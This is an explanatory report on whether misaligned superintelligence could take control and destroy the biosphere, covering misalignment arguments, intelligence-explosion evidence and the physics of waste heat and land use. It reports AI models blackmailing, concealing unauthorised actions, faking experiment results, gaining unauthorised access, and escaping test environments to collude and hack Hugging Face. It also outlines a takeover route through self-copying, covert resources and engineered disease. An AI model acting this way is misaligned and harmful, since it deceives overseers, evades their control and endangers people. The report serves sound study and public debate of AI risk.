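# Will Misaligned AI Destroy the Biosphere This Century, and Would a Global Moratorium Prevent It?

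## What exactly is being claimed?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could kill everyone. The worry goes back at least to the early 2000s. It reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement concerns human extinction, but a smaller group of writers thinks the danger extends to nearly all life.

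The claim is that if companies and governments go on developing AI as they do now, one of them will probably build a system this century that is far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking. That system would have goals its makers did not intend, and it would gain control of the world. In pursuing those goals, it would consume or ruin what living things need to survive, killing all of humanity and most or all other complex life.

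### Terms

*Superintelligence*, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that is substantially more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than ASI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

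Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for more than twenty years, defines it as AI that surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. At a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking every week. The claim depends on ability in science, engineering and strategy, so a system that writes bad poetry could still qualify.

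An AI is *aligned* when it has the goals its makers intend, and *misaligned* when it has others. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which steers every game towards a win whatever its opponent does, though nobody thinks it longs to win. Misalignment comes in degrees. A chatbot that has learned from users' ratings to flatter them is slightly misaligned. Misalignment also differs from misuse, in which people do harm with a system that may be working as its makers intended. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the two for this reason, and stress that an AI needs neither consciousness nor hostility to cause a catastrophe. The claim about the biosphere concerns only misalignment.

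*AI takeover* means that misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world, whether or not anyone dies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control. A takeover might be sudden, or it might happen gradually as institutions hand over one decision after another to AI until nobody can take them back.

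The *default trajectory* is AI development continuing as now, with no new binding limits on how capable systems may become. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar default path, on which the world keeps scaling AI up without collectively agreeing to slow down. A company's own pause does not count as leaving that path. According to *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls that did not bind other developers. Governments may well impose limits, and the claim is about what happens if they do not.

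### From takeover to a sterile planet

People who argue about AI "doom" often have different events in mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the word as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. It quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if someone builds it without more robust alignment, but he describes mass death only as a possible result: "If that happens then most people could die." This section separates four outcomes, ordered by how much it would take to bring each about.

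**Takeover with humans alive.** Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation goes. An AI could bring this about without killing anybody, but it would have to outmanoeuvre or slowly replace human institutions and keep people from regaining control.

**Human extinction, with other life surviving.** Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. People live on every continent, some of them on remote islands, and they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process able to wreck global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise treats the number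 of deaths as a separate question from whether AI takes over. Other species could survive unharmed, for example if an engineered disease infected only humans.

**Collapse of complex life.** Complex life here means animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus (eukaryotes). No single disease could kill them all, because they number millions of species with different needs, living everywhere from mountain soil to the ocean floor. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide. It caused darkness, cooling and ocean acidification, and as many as 60 to 80% of animal species died out (Drabon, Knoll and colleagues, 2024, *Effect of a giant meteorite impact on Paleoarchean surface environments and life*). Yet around 90% of bony fish species survived (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017, *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*), and deep-sea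 creatures hardly suffered. Mammals then spread into habitats the dinosaurs had left. To kill all complex life, a change would have to be worse than that or last much longer, and it would have to reach the sea as well as the land. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that a future AI might, for example, remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

**Sterilisation, microbes included.** Some microbes grow at 120 °C, whereas no known eukaryote (the group that includes animals and plants) grows above 65 °C, according to *The Maximum Growth Temperature for Eukaryotes Is Thermodynamically Driven but Ecologically Contingent*. A slowly overheating planet therefore loses its animals and plants long before its bacteria. In *Swansong Biospheres*, O'Malley-James, Greaves and Raven (2012) expect this sequence as the Sun brightens, with single-celled life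 persisting in some high-latitude refuges for up to 2.8 billion years from now. Microbes also survived the impact, 3.26 billion years ago, of an object 50 to 200 times more massive than the one that killed the dinosaurs. Drabon and colleagues, who studied South African rocks that record the impact, report that it evaporated part of the ocean and darkened the sky. This probably harmed microbes in shallow water, but life in deeper water fared better, and iron-cycling microbes bloomed afterwards.

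Much of the microbial world also lives deep underground, where it is hard to reach. *The Role of Meteorite Impacts in the Origin of Life* puts the organisms living there at 5 to 15% of all biomass on Earth, and at over 90% of the biomass of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms). Sloan and colleagues estimated the minimum energy needed to kill even the tardigrade, a microscopic animal famous for its toughness, by assuming that a 100 °C rise throughout the oceans would be fatal. The oceans hold about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, so heating them that much takes about 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly what the Earth receives in sunlight over a century. Killing the microbes that grow at 120 °C, and those in the rock below, would take more energy.

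Destroying the biosphere is "harder" than causing human extinction in a fairly precise sense. Anything that kills all complex life would ordinarily kill all humans too, while many things that would kill all humans would leave other complex life alive. The destruction of the biosphere therefore can't easily be the more probable outcome. Human extinction need not come first, though, since people might die because the biosphere failed. There is also an exception in which a few humans survive in artificial habitats after other complex life has died out.

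*Biosphere destruction* means the collapse of most or all complex life, including humans apart from that exception. The claim would hold even if microbes survived in hot springs and deep rock.

### Who makes the claim

MIRI is the best-known source of the argument, and its central claim is about people. It holds that if any nation or group soon develops superintelligence using anything resembling current methods, "the most likely outcome is human extinction". Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told a CNN reporter, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means literally everyone, "like the last human drawing the last breath". MIRI wants a globally coordinated and enforced moratorium, a binding halt to superintelligence development for as long as necessary, and its governance team published a draft agreement for one in November 2025.

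MIRI discusses the destruction of other life mostly as part of how it expects humans to die. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources" and wipes out humanity in the process. *The Problem* adds that waste products and heat from self-replicating machinery could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes similar scenarios from people who hold this view, including a planet covered with data centres and power plants, and machines that capture all of the Sun's light.

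Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he wrote that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects that "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth dies". Taken literally, that means sterilising the planet, which goes well beyond destroying the biosphere.

Émile Torres (2022), a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction, had already argued explicitly in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* that the reasoning by which a superintelligence could wipe out humanity also implies that it could obliterate the entire biosphere. In one of Torres's examples, a system told to cure cancer turns the whole planet into cancer laboratories, which would wipe out other species along with humans. Torres therefore called superintelligence an environmental risk and wanted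 a movement against it modelled on the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion.

Torres's conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's. Torres says that a superintelligence *could* destroy the biosphere and that even a low probability of this would be unacceptable, while Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence *would* do so. The rest of this report is about the claim that destruction is probable on the default trajectory, which is closer to Yudkowsky's.

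### Three questions

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose an engineer judges that an old dam has a 10% chance of failing this year, and that if it fails, the town below has an 80% chance of flooding. The chance that the dam floods the town this year is 10% × 80% = 8%. A resident who hears only the 80% estimate will badly overestimate the danger, even if the estimate is correct.

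MIRI's statement about extinction has the form of the 80%. It begins with "if". Someone could accept every word of it and still think catastrophe this century unlikely, because they doubt that anyone will manage to build superintelligence by 2100. To get from MIRI's kind of statement to the claim about the biosphere takes answers to three questions:

1. Will anyone build superintelligence this century?
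2. If so, will it be misaligned and take control?
3. If it takes control, will it destroy the biosphere?

With P for probability, the chance of the whole sequence is:

P(all three) = P(built) × P(takeover, given built) × P(destruction, given takeover)

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the events influence one another, as long as each probability is estimated given the earlier answers. The result covers only this route, so the risks from human misuse of AI and from disasters caused by systems well short of superintelligence would have to be added separately.

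The AI systems of late 2026 are not superintelligent, and Russell stressed to AFP that existential fears do not concern them, but they are improving fast. Axios reported in September 2026 that within a single year the leading models had made "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, in cyber capability and in their ability to speed up AI research. Autonomy means carrying out a long task step by step, checking results along the way, without a person approving each move. AFP reports that OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. According to CNN, scientists use Anthropic's model Claude to help with research on viruses and toxins. The ability that bears most directly on whether anyone will build superintelligence is AI research itself. Rendall and colleagues judge that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, now have a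 crucial role in building new AI, and that this is arguably the early stage of an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still more capable AI.

The question about takeover combines whether a misaligned system would try to gain control with whether it would succeed. It covers every superintelligence built before 2100, so one successful takeover would make the answer yes.

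*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers in turn whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over and whether it is misaligned, and its branches end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Neither covers what would happen to other species, and nor do most published estimates. Estimating the risk to the biosphere therefore also requires the probability that it would be destroyed if AI took over or humans went extinct. That probability depends on what machines could physically do to the planet and on whether an AI in control would have any reason to hold back.

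## Why might a superintelligence turn against its makers, and do today's systems show signs of it?

The case that a superintelligence would seize control has four parts. Developers train AI systems rather than write them, so nobody sets a system's goals directly. Training can produce goals that only resemble the ones the developers intended. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist people. And if that system were far more capable than people, it would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI argues it more briefly in *The Problem*. Almost nobody disputes the first part. The rest is contested, and since the summer of 2026 both sides have had real incidents to argue over.

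### Where an AI's goals come from

A conventional program follows code that people wrote, but a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of many billions of numbers that no person chose. Developers start with random numbers and have the network predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and receives a score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever in the network led to high scores. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are grown rather than crafted. Engineers can look up any number in the network, but they usually can't say what it is for.

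Developers can score only a system's behaviour. Suppose one system has learned to be honest and another has learned to give whatever answer graders approve. As long as the graders catch every lie, both systems tell the truth and earn the same score, so training favours neither. They behave differently only when a lie would go unnoticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by one criterion, how many surviving descendants they left, but people don't try to maximise that number. They like sugar and sex, which used to serve that end, and they have since invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An observer who knew only the criterion would have struggled to predict either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mature goals to be related to its training in similarly odd ways.

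Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has objected that evolution and AI training differ too much for the comparison to hold. Evolution selects genomes, which are compact recipes for brains that then do their own learning. A training algorithm adjusts the network itself, and developers watch the results and correct course as they go, which nobody did for our ancestors. That seems a fair objection to treating evolution as a forecast, but evolution is still an example of a strong optimising process that produced minds with aims other than the one it selected for.

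Some writers on AI risk argue that training will probably give a clever system a bad goal, because very many goals would lead it to behave as intended during training and very few of those are the intended one. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that image classifiers fail on new photographs. The functions that label every training photograph correctly but label new ones at random vastly outnumber those that label both correctly, yet trained classifiers work on new photographs. Training plainly doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, so the number of bad goals is weak evidence that a system will learn one.

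Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted settings of the network's numbers, because training selects settings. A simple function corresponds to far more settings than a convoluted one, so counting settings correctly predicts that classifiers work. Nobody knows whether "do what the developers mean" is simpler for a network to learn than pursuing some other goal while playing along with the developers. Belrose and Pope seem to have refuted the crude version of the argument, and people who relied on it should be somewhat less confident. But Belrose and Pope haven't shown that training produces the intended goal.

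A more hopeful view is that language models may pick up human values because they learn from human writing. *Will artificial superintelligence kill us?* describes a test of this idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. People on the internet love cute cats, so would an AI trained on the internet sacrifice countless cats for a negligible gain in its goal? Anyone who doubts that it would rejects, at least for systems built this way, the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

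MIRI's side replies that a model can know what people value without valuing it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without sharing the murderer's values. Human writing also contains plenty of deceit and cruelty, and after learning from it, models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the transcript of three public lectures, puts most weight on reinforcement learning. He argues that current methods produce models that aim at high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the values a model absorbed from text may matter less with each round of training on tasks, though nobody has measured well how much less.

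### Why a wrong goal would lead to conflict

An AI whose only aim is to prove theorems would have reason to gather computers, avoid being switched off and get round any rule limiting which machines it may use, only because these would help it prove more theorems. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* concludes that a superintelligence without worthwhile goals would try to acquire and control all available resources.

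The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, who review this argument as "the Problem of Power-Seeking", describe it as holding under certain assumptions. One assumption concerns how far the system's goal extends. A system whose only goal was to finish today's report within its budget would have little use for a second data centre. MIRI answers in *The Problem* that goal-oriented behaviour is economically useful, so companies will build systems that have it. That prediction has so far been right. Developers now compete to build agents that work for days without supervision, and such agents have to keep pursuing an aim and get past obstacles. It is less clear whether they will also have aims that outlast the job.

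Another assumption is that seizing control would be worth the risk to the AI. A little arithmetic helps here. Let *p* be the system's chance of succeeding if it tries, W the value to it of success, L the value of failure, and C the value of simply continuing to cooperate. A system that weighs outcomes in this way would try if

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

Suppose a misaligned system values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 30. It will cooperate while its chance of success is below 30% and turn against its makers once the chance is higher. An increase in its ability can therefore change its behaviour even if its goals stay the same. The system might stay peaceful if cooperation gets it most of what it wants (a value of 95, say), or if people manage to keep its chance of success low.

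### Could it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with superintelligence to a chess game against Stockfish. A spectator can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. For the same reason, they decline to forecast exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Their book does include one invented story, in which an AI copies itself out of its developer's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and later releases an engineered disease.

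Christiano expects AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. A system could plausibly begin by quietly running copies of itself on machines its developers do not control, earning or stealing money, and paying or persuading people to do physical work for it. It would avoid open conflict until it could defend itself and keep its own power and hardware supplied. Christiano also warns that shutting the systems down would be harder than it sounds. Copies might be running where nobody has looked, and by then banks, hospitals and armies may depend on them.

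The best-known critics of this picture are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Humans, they point out, owe their power mostly to technology and institutions and only partly to their brains, so a capable system gains power only when someone connects it to things that matter. They expect companies to do this slowly, because companies demand reliability in minor jobs before trusting a system with major ones, and can meanwhile use monitoring, access limits and fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far exceed human ability in some of the skills a takeover needs. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests,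 because chance limits everyone in those fields.

This argument still looks strong for anything that takes factories, laboratories or the consent of many people. It is weaker for computers, because hacking yields power directly, without anyone granting it, and in 2026 AI agents repeatedly gained access that nobody had given them. The view that human skill is already near the ceiling has also held up better in some fields than in others. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. But computers can easily check answers in those fields, which they can't easily do in politics.

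### What today's systems have done

Much of the early evidence came from staged tests. In a 2025 study, researchers placed 16 models from several developers inside fictional companies and gave them access to email. The models faced a threat of replacement or a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. In one test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), which summarises this research, notes that the designers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the rate does not show how often it would do this in ordinary use. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that several later models, after changes to their training, never attempted blackmail in the same test. The company cautioned that the newer models might know of the test, and that a perfect score did not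 guarantee safety elsewhere.

A follow-up in the summer of 2026 tested other simulated situations, including sabotage of code and help with covering up fraud. In a research scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. In one run, it altered files to make an experiment appear to work, although it had never applied the change the experiment was meant to study. The researchers warn that 20 runs of scenarios chosen to find faults can't support a ranking of models. Still, the results make it hard to treat the blackmail as a quirk of one test.

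The incidents outside simulations are more telling in one respect, because nobody had designed them to tempt the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. After finding the fourth, it searched roughly 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Such cases were therefore rare, and the models involved were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

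The false briefing partly excuses the models. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as its own security. It also discussed a separate case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately connected it.

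In a smaller episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 was creating examples of interaction with web pages when it found a page about an unsolved killing, invented a tip and submitted it to the police. The message went to spam. The model's instructions had ruled out several sensitive actions but hadn't mentioned submitting forms, and Exame adds that episodes like this don't by themselves demonstrate a general intention to deceive. That is surely right, since carelessness about consequences explains the episode well enough, but such carelessness is also a kind of misalignment.

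The most serious incident so far happened at OpenAI. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and attacked Hugging Face for several days, with hundreds of agents eventually joining in. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the episode with Redwood Research. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information.

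The attack came after months of smaller escapes. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, that the big waves of online activity came in June, and that the agents began hacking other companies in July. They write that OpenAI gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

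People read the Hugging Face attack very differently. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Yudkowsky and colleagues go further and describe the summer's swarms as groups that chose leaders and acquired resources. By contrast, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers disclaim any expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and is skeptical of talk of AI "civilizations". But it accepts that the agents broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating.

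Volition probably matters less to the argument about superintelligence than it seems to. The argument requires that a system keep working towards an aim its makers didn't intend and treat their restrictions as obstacles to get round. The agents did both. But as far as anyone can tell, their aim was to do well on a test, which is small and temporary, and some way short of seeking control over their makers.

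### Judging a stronger system by a weaker one

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate risk from such evidence. Anthropic argued that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows of would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know of is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

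In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that their best guess was that the risk was low. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed this far more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

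If METR is right about the reason, the reassurance is temporary because of the inequality. A system with a 1% chance of winning a conflict will cooperate whether its goals are good or bad, so an observer can learn almost nothing about its goals from its good behaviour. The difference would show only in a system that could win, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that humanity wouldn't get a second try if that system's goals were bad.

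Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

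Present misbehaviour doesn't prove that stronger systems will behave worse. A more capable model may understand better what people want from it, and the blackmail results did improve when Anthropic changed its training. But recent incidents have shown that reinforcement learning, as companies now practise it, produces systems that break rules to reach a target, and that their makers have not reliably prevented this. Five years ago that was a prediction. Optimists and pessimists are both still extrapolating when they predict whether such systems would acquire large and lasting ambitions.

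Critics have also attacked the assumption that there will be a single test. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, complained that MIRI implicitly assumes a very fast transition to superintelligence and therefore skips important steps in its argument. If the transition is slow, there will be many systems of middling ability, and some of the misaligned ones will try too early and fail, which will warn everyone else. The Hugging Face attack might be such a warning. The speed of progress will determine how many more there are and how long people have to act on them.

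### The intelligence explosion

Whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research accelerates or peters out depends on two numbers, and a model that economists use for research in general shows how. Let A be the level of AI technology and S the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is then roughly proportional to

S^λ × A^(−β)

where λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) how much harder new ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. While humans do the research, S grows slowly. Once AI does it, S rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each tenfold improvement in the technology makes progress about 26% faster, and the process feeds on itself. If λ is 0.4 instead, each tenfold improvement makes progress about 21% slower and the explosion fizzles. Research also needs computers for experiments, and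 AI can't multiply those as quickly as it can multiply its own labour.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public attempt to see whether the loop has started. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, mainly as an assistant to human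 researchers. It found no significant bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it isn't sure of its current one.

Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive on average, far more than a doubling, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The gap between 12 and 2 is probably due partly to wishful thinking and partly to the difference between doing one's own tasks faster and speeding up the whole project. METR (2026) had examined a similar gap in July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but that doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding had been half the job,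 and if the new code is as good as the old, one standard economic model implies that researchers' output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

METR's estimate is uncertain. METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, that factors other than AI also helped Anthropic's research, and that the company's earlier growth rate was unusually low, which makes the later increase look larger. It says the figure could also be too low, partly because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive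 and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data about its own research later in November and, on a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although its employees found AI assistance very valuable. Sceptics add that the gains of recent years came with huge increases in spending and computing power that may not continue, and that gains on simulated tests can be hard to find in the wider economy.

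In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A few days after this review, Anthropic decided that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger its threshold for automated research. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not say so with confidence given METR's estimate.

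How much this shortens the time to learn from failures depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years. If it kept doubling every year, that progress would take two and a half. METR has only about one year of data on the faster growth, too little to rule out either path.

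## How could machines physically destroy the biosphere?

Suppose a misaligned AI has taken over and runs the world's mines, factories and power plants. To destroy the biosphere, it would have to change the temperature, light, land or air by more than complex life can survive, or release something that spreads by itself. Whether it could do this is easier to investigate than whether it would want to, because most of these changes take an amount of energy, material or time that can be estimated.

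### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A computer chip turns the electricity it uses into heat, and a car's fuel ends up warming the engine, the brakes and the road. The Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it into space. If machines released much more heat, the surface would warm until it radiated the extra away.

A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, counted from absolute zero. The temperature therefore rises only with the fourth root of the total heat:

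T = T₀ × (1 + Q/F)^(1/4)

Here T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature of 288 K (15 °C), F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs and Q is the heat from machines. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used a similar equation to work out how long an industrial civilisation could keep growing on its home planet.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. People used about 2 × 10¹³ watts in 2022, roughly six thousand times less, which by the formula warms the Earth by about 0.01 °C. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap nearly seventy times as much heat as this energy use releases. But if energy use grew a thousandfold, it would release heat equal to a sixth of the absorbed sunlight and warm the Earth by about 11 °C.

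Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since around 1800. A thousandfold increase would take about 300 years at 2.3% a year, but only 26 years at 30%. No economy has sustained growth close to 30% for decades, partly because workers take twenty years to raise and train. Factories that robots build and run would not have that limit, which is why such a rate is worth considering.

Balbi and Lingam identify three levels of warming that matter for life. For each one, the table gives the energy use that would produce it, calculated from the formula, and the time needed to reach that energy use from today's level.

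| Warming | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide, if the warming is fast | 500 times | 273 | 24 |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,050 times | 306 | 27 |
| 42 °C | "Moist greenhouse", in which the planet loses much of its water | 4,300 times | 368 | 32 |

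At 30% growth, the top and bottom rows are only eight years apart. The warming figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Balbi and Lingam's formula gave 0.36 °C of warming for the heat from heavily industrialised regions, while climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

The sea would warm far more slowly than the land. Warming all of it by 42 °C takes about 2.3 × 10²⁶ joules. Machines at the level in the bottom row would release about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, so this would take more than 80 years even if all the heat stayed in the water. By 2100, waste heat could therefore make the land and surface waters lethal, ending most complex life, while much of the deep sea was still cool. Killing the toughest microbes would mean pushing the average temperature past 120 °C. Machines would have to use nearly 15,000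 times as much energy as people do now to do that, and by then the heat would be damaging the machines too.

To make the planet uninhabitable within a few months, as MIRI suggests it could, self-replicating machinery would have to grow far faster. Heating just the top 50 metres of the sea by 40 °C in six months takes around 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Starting from today's total energy use, machines would have to double their output about thirteen times, or once every two weeks. Physics doesn't rule this out, since bacteria multiply much faster. But no factory comes anywhere near that rate, so the suggestion depends on machines that reproduce more like microbes than factories.

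The risk of a heat catastrophe also depends on the energy source. Fusion, fission, fossil fuels and power beamed down from collectors in orbit all add heat that the climate would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, and they add heat only because they are darker than what they replace. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most about 30% as much heat as fusion for the same power, though real panels would add more because they waste much of the sunlight they collect. Even perfectly black panels over the entire planet would warm it by only about 27 °C, well short of a moist greenhouse.

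A civilisation that can build in space could avoid overheating its planet. Balbi and Lingam describe moving energy-hungry industry off the planet, or shading the planet to offset the heat. An AI might do either just to keep its own computers cool. So waste heat threatens the biosphere this century only in a possible but specific case, where an automated economy grows at something like 30% a year for three decades, runs mostly on fusion or a similar source, and stays on the ground.

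### Land and food

Solar power would run short of space long before it overheated anything. Averaged over day and night and all latitudes, the ground receives about 185 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it supply about 46. Panels on all the world's cropland, some 15 million square kilometres, would supply about 34 times today's energy use, and panels on all land would supply a little over 300 times. An economy running on ground-based solar and growing 30% a year would need an area equal to all cropland after 13 or 14 years, and to all land after 22.

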